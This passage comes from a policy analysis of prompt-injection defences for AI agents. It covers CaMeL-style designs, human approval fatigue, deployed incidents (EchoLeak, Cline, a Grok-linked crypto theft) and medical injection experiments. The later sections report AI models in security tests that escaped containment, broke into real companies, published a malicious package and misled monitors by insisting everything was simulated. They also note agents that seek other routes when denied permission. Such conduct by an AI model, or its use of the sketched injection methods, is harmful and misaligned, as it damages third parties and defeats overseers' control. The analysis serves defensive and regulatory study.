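Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action that could harm the system or its surroundings. They describe six ways to achieve this, each of which still leaves some attacks possible.

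| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A malicious user can trigger the wrong action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which software or another model combines with the rest | Falsify the answer for its own document |
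| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside data, while another reads that data but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models in a set order | Falsify the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a request | Distort the request itself |

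Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with reasoning and ten case studies, but don't measure attacks stopped or tasks completed. The reasoning is fairly easy to check because the patterns are simple. One case study is a tool that ranks CVs. If all the CVs go into a single prompt, one of them can contain a hidden instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a particular company. In the map-reduce version, a separate copy of the model reads each CV and returns only fixed details, such as years of experience and highest degree, and software ranks the CVs.

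If the model scores each CV separately, hidden text can raise only the score of the CV that contains it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason that a candidate could get the same result by submitting a particularly good-looking CV. Separate scoring is an improvement, but a better candidate may still drop a place and lose an interview.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. It follows the "code, then execute" pattern and also labels data. Suppose a hospital clerk asks an AI assistant to book the patient named in a letter into the right clinic and email the appointment date to the patient's doctor.

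1. A planning model reads the clerk's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that finds the specialty in the letter, books the next free appointment and sends the email.
2. Conventional software runs the program. When the program needs information from the letter, the software calls a second model, which can read text but cannot use tools.
3. The software stores the second model's answer and labels it with where it came from and who may see it. The planning model never sees the answer.
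4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the hospital's policies. If the call breaks a policy, the software blocks it or asks a person.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) label anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. If a text is based on two documents, only people who may read both documents may read it. They consider two policies enough for most practical cases. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and can require the same of the action's details. The second allows data to be sent only to people who may read it.

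A hidden instruction to email the patient's records to a stranger would therefore fail for two reasons: the program contains no such step, and the stranger is not a permitted reader. Hidden text could still make the second model answer "cardiology" when the letter is about a rash. The hospital could require the specialty to come from trusted data, but then a person would have to approve every booking based on a letter.

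CaMeL at first seemed to reduce task completion only slightly. Singh and Srinivasa report that it completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from deterministic defences of this kind at up to 30%. They add that such comparisons are unfair to the secure agents, which had to finish without human approval, while the undefended agents were free to take actions a careful user would want to approve.

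Later tests have been less favourable. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. The success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test with 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor, the detector that preserved 90% of tasks. A hospital that chose CaMeL on these results would give up most of the assistant's usefulness for a security advantage that could be due to chance.

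*INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, which checks every tool call against written rules. Neither control reduced attacks by a statistically significant amount across five models. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. In its developers' main evaluation on AgentDojo, Progent had reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

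*INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations of the two controls for agents that work through a command line. A single command-line tool can do almost anything, so rules about tools are probably harder to write for these agents. Even so, the results show that a hospital cannot assume a control will work as well in its own system as it did in the original test.

### What the newer designs add

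Several 2026 designs are meant to complete tasks that CaMeL prevents. Kolluri and colleagues give the planning model the labels and policies so that it can avoid steps the software would block. On AgentDojo, their agent completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than an earlier secure agent and cut the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before deciding each click, which would expose the planning model to an attacker's text. The planning model instead writes a plan that covers every situation it can foresee, and a second model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo.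 The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues disguised a link inside an advertisement as a cookie banner. The agent followed its plan for closing cookie banners, clicked the link, and landed on a site the attacker controlled. CaMeL's policies do not easily prevent this, because a rule can restrict a tool that sends emails but can do little to restrict a click, whose effect depends on what is on the screen.

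*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents working together. The planning model writes its program before seeing any tool output, so the system needs a description of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Writing these descriptions is a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds formal verification to CaMeL, another sign that researchers think the basic design is worth building on.

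The best security result comes from *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), in which software enforces a policy fixed before the agent sees any planted text. No attack succeeded in the four AgentDojo task sets, even when the attacker could watch the defended agent and keep refining the attack. The agent completed moderately fewer tasks than an undefended one in three of the sets. However, these results assume ideal policies. In a hospital, somebody would have to write the policies, and a mistake could let an attack through or block a necessary appointment.

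### Human approval and its failure rate

When software cannot tell whether an action is safe, designers often have it ask a person, but people miss dangerous actions too. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, most approved a dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In everyday use of Anthropic's programming agent, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This difference suggests that they pay more attention to one meaningful question than to a stream of small ones. However, most of the permission requests are probably safe, and people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

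Many approval requests also give people too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products show a raw command on a single line, and a few ask only whether to allow an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do (some involved both).

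*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents look for another route when someone denies them permission, so a hijacked agent may get several chances to do harm. It also warns that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Kaptein and colleagues add that a person may approve a harmless final step without knowing that an earlier step broke a rule.

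Asking users fewer questions should reduce their fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs for an agent. The user can approve each of the ten actions, or check the email once and declare it trustworthy. The second method is much less tiring, but it makes one decision far more important. If the email contains white text on a white background, the user will vouch for text they cannot see.

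Most of this evidence comes from programming. A clinician who knows the patient may check more carefully than a paid tester, or may be too busy to check at all. A hospital that relies on clinicians to approve drafts should test its own staff, for example by inserting harmless errors into drafts during a trial and counting how many they catch.

### Logs and incident response

David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which may mean keeping the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls can be an early warning. Logging works less well against an attacker who has practised on another copy of the same product, because the failures will be in someone else's logs.

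Someone also has to notice the attack in the logs. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent may invent a plausible explanation for what it did, and that records of an agent's actions are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Software can search logs for forbidden actions, but it will have more trouble detecting a routine case that the assistant has marked as urgent, because the log entry looks like that of any other urgent case.

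Once the hospital discovers an attack, staff can suspend the assistant, revoke its logins, trace the affected patients and correct their records. These steps limit how long the attack lasts. Staff can also restore a cancelled appointment, but they cannot retrieve medical records sent to a stranger or undo a dose a patient has already taken.

### Three versions of a hospital assistant

A hospital that receives thousands of referral letters might want an AI assistant to process them. A patient who wants an earlier appointment, someone seeking opioids, or a criminal looking for medical records could attack the assistant by forging a letter or hiding text in a real one.

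In the first version, the assistant reads the letter and may then search records, book appointments, prescribe drugs and send emails. A successful injection can make the assistant do anything its account allows, such as ordering opioids for the attacker, cancelling other patients' appointments, changing an allergy record or emailing files to a stranger. A detector would make such attacks rarer, but the worst outcome would be just as bad. Requiring clinicians to approve every prescription would help if they checked each one properly.

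In the second version, a model without tools reads one letter at a time and fills in a form. The form has a list of specialties, three levels of urgency, standard codes for symptoms and current drugs, and a numerical dose, with no space for free text. Conventional software rejects any disallowed value, compares the drugs and doses with the pharmacy's records, and adds the patient to a clinic's waiting list. The software takes the patient's identity from the electronic referral instead of the letter, so text hidden in the letter cannot direct the form to another patient's record.

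An injection can no longer send an email, prescribe a drug or pass instructions to another model, but it can still falsify the form. It could mark a patient with mild back pain as urgent, pushing a sicker patient down the list, or omit a symptom that suggests cancer. In a case study of a similar medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that a fixed format leaves no room for prompt injection in a summary of symptoms. That is true of injected instructions, but a false value in the correct format would pass.

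Hiding text in a genuine letter can gain an attacker more than an ordinary lie would. A clinician who reads the letter might question a visible lie, and the doctor who signed the letter could be held to account for it. Hidden text leaves the visible letter truthful, so neither doctor has any reason to suspect it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues often argue that an injection which only falsifies a document gains the attacker no more than an ordinary lie, and this is mostly true of a forged letter. The hospital could reduce the advantage of hidden text by converting each letter to an image and giving the model only what a person would see, though very faint text might survive.

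In the third version, the model summarises the letter and drafts a booking or prescription, but nothing happens until a clinician approves it. The model has no tools, and the software displays the draft as plain text because a link or an automatically loaded image could leak data. An injection can still make the model write almost anything in the draft. The draft might include an invented medical history or the wrong dose, or leave out an allergy.

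Omissions are especially hard to catch. If a summary leaves out an allergy mentioned in the letter, a clinician who reads only the summary cannot know about it unless software also checks the hospital's own records. The clinician would probably notice the omission by reading the whole letter, but then the summary would save little time. The third version puts a qualified person in charge, but its protection therefore depends on how much of the original work that person repeats.

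The second version is safer for routine cases because its limits hold even when staff are tired. The hospital could combine it with the third by sending a clinician the original letter whenever the form shows high urgency, conflicts with existing records, or does not fit the case. The hospital should also have clinicians read a random sample of the other letters, because an attacker who makes a serious case look routine would otherwise escape review. Neither arrangement guarantees that the information is true, and a clerk reading the letters could not guarantee it either.

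### What should count as proven effectiveness

The Joint Research Centre thought that some systems might not be able to comply without new controls that are proven to work. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is meant to supply objective criteria for what counts as proof. Four kinds of evidence would make a convincing case that a new control works.

Developers should say what an attacker can change and know, and what counts as a successful attack. Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the task and the tools and can roughly predict the plan. Singh and Srinivasa exclude attackers who adapt to the defence. A control that works only against attackers who do not adapt has passed an easier test. The definition of a successful attack should include causing false content, because otherwise a control could score perfectly while the hospital assistant omits allergies.

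Controls need adaptive testing, in which testers attack the control itself and keep adjusting their attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests with fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overestimate protection. In its own tests, a deterministic output filter stopped every leak of a planted secret in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the filter protects the secrets tested, but a filter that looks for a known secret will not detect a false diagnosis. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports no successful attacks, but it ran only five trials with each of two policies. With so few trials, the true attack success rate for each policy could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

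A test of a control must also include attacks that would succeed without it. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to attack its automatic permission check, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the check, so the result shows very little about how much protection the check added. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model.

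People other than a control's developers should be able to get similar results with it in a different system. CaMeL and Progent completed a much smaller share of tasks in later tests than in their developers' evaluations. Some of the difference may come from how the later researchers adapted them, but a hospital would also have to adapt them.

Mathematical guarantees do not remove the need for repetition. A proof can establish that software will enforce a policy, but not that the hospital chose the right policy, labelled every source correctly or left no route around the software.

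Field data show how staff and attackers behave outside a test. Anthropic examined programming sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its automatic check. Users chose the setting themselves, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Field data also miss attacks that nobody discovers. A hospital could partly correct for this by sending itself test letters with harmless hidden instructions.

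All four kinds of evidence should include the burden the control places on users. A system that refuses every request is secure but useless. Staff will bypass or switch off a control that gets in their way, after which it protects no one. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Anthropic's programming agent had created a rule letting some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability.

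### Uses that controls can and cannot make safe

Controls are most likely to be enough when designers know the steps in advance and the model's answer is a number or an item from a short list, which software can check. A bank could use a language model to copy income and debts from an applicant's documents if it checks the figures against payroll and credit records. An employer could use one to extract years of experience from CVs if it verifies the details before making an offer. Hidden text in either kind of document can introduce a false value, but both organisations already need a way to catch applicants who lie.

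The second version of the hospital assistant is close to this category. Its software can block unauthorised actions, but a symptom is harder to check than a salary, so the hospital still needs clinicians to review uncertain cases. Whether that is enough depends on how often false forms get through and how badly they harm patients.

Controls work less well when the model has to exercise broad judgement, such as assessing a job candidate's potential or writing a medical summary that captures an unusual combination of symptoms. Restricting the answer to a fixed form would remove much of the model's usefulness for these tasks, but an injection can manipulate a free-text answer. A person can check the answer against the original document, though a more thorough check reduces the time the model saves.

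External controls are hardest to apply when untrusted text has to determine what the agent does. Suppose a power company wants an agent to read suppliers' technical bulletins and make whatever changes the suppliers recommend. If the company fixes the agent's plan in advance, the agent cannot respond to an unexpected recommendation. If the agent may follow any recommendation, an attacker can forge a bulletin to make it shut down equipment. The company could restrict the agent to a few reversible changes or have an engineer approve each one, but the agent would then be less independent than the company wanted.

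Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about general-purpose agents. They think these agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, and they recommend building agents for specific applications instead. The third premise is therefore too pessimistic about narrow systems whose results software can check, but it still holds for agents that need both instructions from outsiders and the power to act on them.

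## What has gone wrong in deployed systems

Attackers have already done some damage through AI agents that read outsiders' text and can act on it, as would be expected if these agents have no proven protection. In May 2026 an attacker used a public post to take cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000 through two AI products. But most of the public evidence comes from researchers' tests, and the best-documented real attacks did little lasting harm.

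### Weakness, exploitation and harm

A researcher demonstrates a weakness by making an attack work, usually on a test account or a copy of the product. An attacker exploits the weakness by using it against a real target without permission. Harm is what the victim loses, such as money, privacy or health. Exploitation does not always cause harm, because another safeguard may stop the attack or the attacker may choose not to do damage.

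Demonstrations are common because they take little effort and researchers want to publish them. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. A criminal needs a motive and a way to reach a system that holds something valuable, and the attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it. Harm is even harder to record, because somebody would have to connect a late diagnosis or a lost job interview with text hidden in a document months earlier.

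Ordinary software shows a similar gap between recorded vulnerabilities and known exploitation. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the vulnerabilities recorded. The share was 1.9% a year earlier. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had discovered with AI tools, 14 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited.

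The share fell because the number of recorded vulnerabilities grew sharply, not because attackers became less active. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2025 (194) and 2024 (196).

The 1.4% figure is also a poor guide to the danger of any one product, because it counts vulnerabilities rather than victims, and a single flaw in popular software can expose thousands of organisations. Most recorded vulnerabilities are specific mistakes, whereas an attacker can reword a failed prompt injection and try again. The comparison still shows that a successful demonstration is weak evidence that anyone will carry out the attack.

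### Three cases from deployed products

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. When Copilot retrieved the email as background for an answer, instructions hidden in the email made it put confidential data into a web address, which the employee's browser then contacted automatically.

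*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several safeguards in turn. The email's wording did not trigger Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions. Copilot removed links to outside websites but missed those written in a less common format. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but Reddy and Gujral report that one of these, belonging to Microsoft Teams, could pass the data on. This last safeguard was deterministic but enforced the wrong rule, as in Singh and Srinivasa's experiments.

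Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its patch in May. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It had been demonstrated, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The patch fixed this flaw but did not stop language models from following instructions in emails.

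The second case involves a real intruder. Cline makes a programming agent that developers install on their computers. In December 2025 the company began using Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on its public project page. Anyone with an account could post a report, and the sorting agent could run commands. It had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared temporary storage with the software that published new versions. An attacker could therefore use a bug report to obtain the credentials for releasing software in Cline's name.

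In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan says he reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only when he published the findings on 9 February. It removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left a stolen one working. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they held valid credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

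On 17 February someone used the surviving credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) puts the exposure at about eight hours. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users had not asked for, and Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data. The harm stayed this low because the intruder chose not to publish something destructive, which Cline's defences would not have stopped.

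The unauthorised release is certain, but the use of prompt injection is an inference. Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in but is not sure it was the one used, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also uses the word "reportedly". The failure to cancel a stolen credential was an ordinary security mistake unrelated to AI.

The clearest case of malicious exploitation in 2026 involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an agent that transfers cryptocurrency when users ask it to in public posts. Bankrbot's developer had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X, though the attacker had deleted the original message. The attacker wrote a payment instruction in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot.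 Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion tokens to the attacker.

The tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The developer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the community would discuss the rest. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developer left out that rule when rewriting the agent. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients could also have blocked the transfer.

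The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classes the theft as actual harm to property in its incident monitor entry *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Grok only translated a message, but the theft was possible because its output had authority over money. A hospital would make the same mistake if it let one assistant treat another's summary of a letter as an order for a drug.

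### Experiments in medicine

Medicine has the most detailed experiments of any high-risk field, but they measure what models write, not what happens to patients. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models that interpret images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of skin, and added an instruction to describe the organ but say it looked healthy. Some of the instructions were in the images, in letters too faint or too small for a person to notice easily.

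Clusmann and colleagues carried out 594 attacks. In the table, the error rate for their study is the share of cancers that a model missed. A later study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, measured accuracy on eight surgical tasks. Its error rate is the share of wrong answers after an attack written in the text of the prompt.

| Model | Task | Errors without attack | Errors with attack |
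|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Cancer images | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cancer images | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Cancer images | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | Cancer images | 41% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Surgery | 26% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Surgery | 20% | 55% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | Surgery | 35% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Surgery | 30% | 79% |

All eight models are now old, so these rates are out of date. Even without an attacker, the first four missed between 17% and 41% of cancers that looked highly suspicious, so nobody should have relied on them. The surgical study is more useful as a replication, because it found the same weakness in newer models and on a different task. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted attacks better than its predecessor but still got more than half of its answers wrong under attack.

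Clusmann and colleagues also asked a second copy of each model to check the first one's answer and look for malicious content in the image. This did not help three of the four models. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to behave ethically reduced the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%. Both safeguards relied on a model that the same image could mislead.

*Coupled or Independent?* (2026) cites related results for skin images and tissue samples. In the tissue study, the misleading text was incidental, not planted by an attacker. A hospital would therefore have reason to remove stray writing from images even if it expected no attacks.

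Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, studied chatbots that advise patients. They wrote 12 conversations in which the attacker wanted the chatbot to recommend something useless or dangerous, such as an opioid for a headache. They ran each conversation three times on each of three small models, with and without an attack. The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an attack, the chatbots gave the unsafe advice in 4 of 108. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later.

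Those models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) are old too. In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on larger models, aiming to make them recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in five conversations out of five, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five. The test used only one scenario, and with five trials, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Newer models have since replaced these.

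The set-up matters more than the sample size. In the test of larger models, malicious code in the patient's browser added hidden text to the patient's own message. The model received the attack as part of its user's message, so training it to distrust documents and web pages would not have helped. An attacker who controls the browser could also bypass the model and change the answer on the screen. Lee and colleagues show that these models would give lethal advice when given false evidence, but they do not show how often an outsider could get that evidence to a model in a hospital.

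These tests have come closest to a live medical service in Utah, where a pilot allows an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. In January 2026 the security company Mindgard attacked Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that after Mindgard gave the chatbot invented regulatory updates, it tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. Mindgard reported the problem twice, and Doctronic's support desk closed both tickets within days.

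But Mindgard had not tested the system that renews prescriptions in Utah. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic says this system gets the list of drugs from the patient's records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and is limited to 190 medicines, none of them controlled substances. Software checks doses against outside databases. If this description is accurate, these limits are deterministic controls, and a patient who talked the chatbot into promising more OxyContin would not receive any. However, the evidence for these limits comes from the company and the state office that approved the pilot. Mindgard, which sells security testing, said it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed.

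### Security tests that reached real companies

The most serious intrusions of 2026 involved no outside attacker. AI developers test whether their models can break into computers, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

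Anthropic then searched its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The testers had told each model to find a secret on a fictional company's computers and said it had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

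Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

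In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

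Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos says the OpenAI breach is more about containment than about an attacker, and he draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. He is right about the cause. In the Anthropic cases, the isolation of a model instructed to attack depended on one network setting, which neither company had checked. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. It says several measures could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran. But even a correct setting can fail, as when OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

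Containment only partly explains what happened. In July, Anthropic thought the models had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after closer study, it concluded that they had disregarded evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly to finish their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

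In a simulated version of the test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the surroundings really were simulated. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Anthropic's filters for released models would have blocked the three main incidents.

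A hospital assistant is not told to attack anyone, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But a hospital could also be relying on a single unchecked setting. If only one network rule keeps an assistant out of the pharmacy system, the hospital should try to reach that system from the assistant's account before the assistant goes live, and again whenever a supplier changes something.

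### Why so little harm is known

Some harm probably goes unreported, because victims can miss an intrusion and a criminal would not tell them about it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion until Anthropic reviewed its own records and told them.

Few organisations have given AI the power to make high-risk decisions alone. The Utah pilot, which began around the start of 2026, was the first of its kind in the United States, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it a "precedent-shattering milestone". We can infer very little from its safety record so far about hospitals that might connect an agent to far more than a list of routine medicines.

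Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Google searched an archive of two to three billion web pages a month for hidden instructions aimed at AI. Most of those it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests to leave a site alone. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google suggests that criminals weigh the effort of an attack against the likely gain, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and the AI systems too unreliable to be worth hijacking.

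Google's search excluded most social media and private emails, and it looked for familiar phrases, so it would miss a carefully worded attack. It also found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Later reports also suggest that the threat is growing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites that the security company Zscaler caught using hidden text to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. Established companies have tried prompt injection too. According to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026), Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions as a measure against abuse, and has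 said it will stop.

One reading of this record is that researchers overstate the danger. They have published working attacks for years, yet the known losses are small even though millions of people use AI assistants. Microsoft patched EchoLeak before any known attacker used it. In Utah, if Doctronic's account is right, ordinary software makes an alarming demonstration nearly irrelevant to prescriptions. This reading is fairly convincing for assistants that can only answer questions, because hijacking the model often gains an attacker nothing worth the trouble.

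The other reading is that exposure is still low, which better fits the cases where an agent holds something valuable. Strangers could reach Grok's wallet and Cline's publishing credentials, and someone took both. The losses stayed small because the wallet held a limited sum, most of which came back, and because Cline's intruder installed a harmless program. That kind of luck would not protect a hospital whose agent can prescribe medication.

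The incident record lacks the figures needed to choose between these readings with any confidence. VulnCheck can calculate what share of recorded vulnerabilities have been exploited. Calculating a similar rate for AI would require knowing how many agents both read text from strangers and can take actions, and how many attacks they face. Without those figures, the absence of known harm is reasonable evidence about the limited systems already in use, but poor evidence about the more powerful agents that hospitals and power companies have barely begun to deploy.

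## "State of the art" and the security standards

The incident record is too limited for a hospital to judge from it how secure its AI assistant must be, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires only an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. The EU relies on technical standards to turn such general requirements into steps that a provider can follow and an inspector can check.

### How a legal duty becomes a standard

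The European Commission first asks standards bodies to write a standard that supports a particular law. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, which together consist of 34 national standards bodies, according to Euronews (2025). Their joint committee on AI writes a draft and sends it to the Commission for review. The national bodies then gather comments and vote, a stage called the enquiry. If the Commission approves the finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

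Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the law presumes that companies that follow one comply with the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden then shifts to public authorities to prove that a product does not comply.

The case against deployment assumes that whoever wants to deploy a system must show that it is safe enough. A harmonised security standard reverses that burden of proof. If a CV-screening tool follows the standard and a regulator suspects that hidden text can still manipulate it, the regulator would have to prove it. A weak standard could therefore be worse than none, because it would protect providers who had not shown that their products were safe enough.

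A non-governmental organisation complained that private bodies were writing these far-reaching standards without enough transparency. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more transparent.

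### Accepted practice and the newest research

In European standardisation, "state of the art" means generally accepted good practice, based on established results from science and experience, rather than the newest and best, as in everyday English. It excludes techniques that researchers are still testing, however promising.

Restricting an agent's permissions and running it in a sandbox are accepted practice. The attention gates that Shilov and colleagues built into language models are still experimental. Several research groups have built on CaMeL, which separates the planning model from outsiders' text, but its results vary too much between tests to call it accepted practice yet.

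This definition sets a minimum, since a provider that ignores accepted practice will struggle to argue that its security is appropriate. It also limits what a standard can demand. The limit does little harm for ordinary websites, because accepted practice includes parameterised queries, which fix SQL injection. But accepted practice for language models makes prompt injection rarer or less harmful without removing the weakness, so a provider could follow all of it and still sell a dangerous product.

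The Joint Research Centre concluded in 2023 that a standard can cover a security weakness only once a mature remedy exists. The legal duty applies even when there is no such remedy, so providers of the newest AI technologies have to prove compliance without a standard to rely on.

The argument is strong for remedies inside the model but weaker for controls around it. Isolation and restricted permissions are mature techniques from ordinary computer security, and a standard could require them for an agent even though nobody can repair its model. However, the evidence of how much protection these controls give in a particular high-risk use is not yet mature.

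### The steps in the draft security standard

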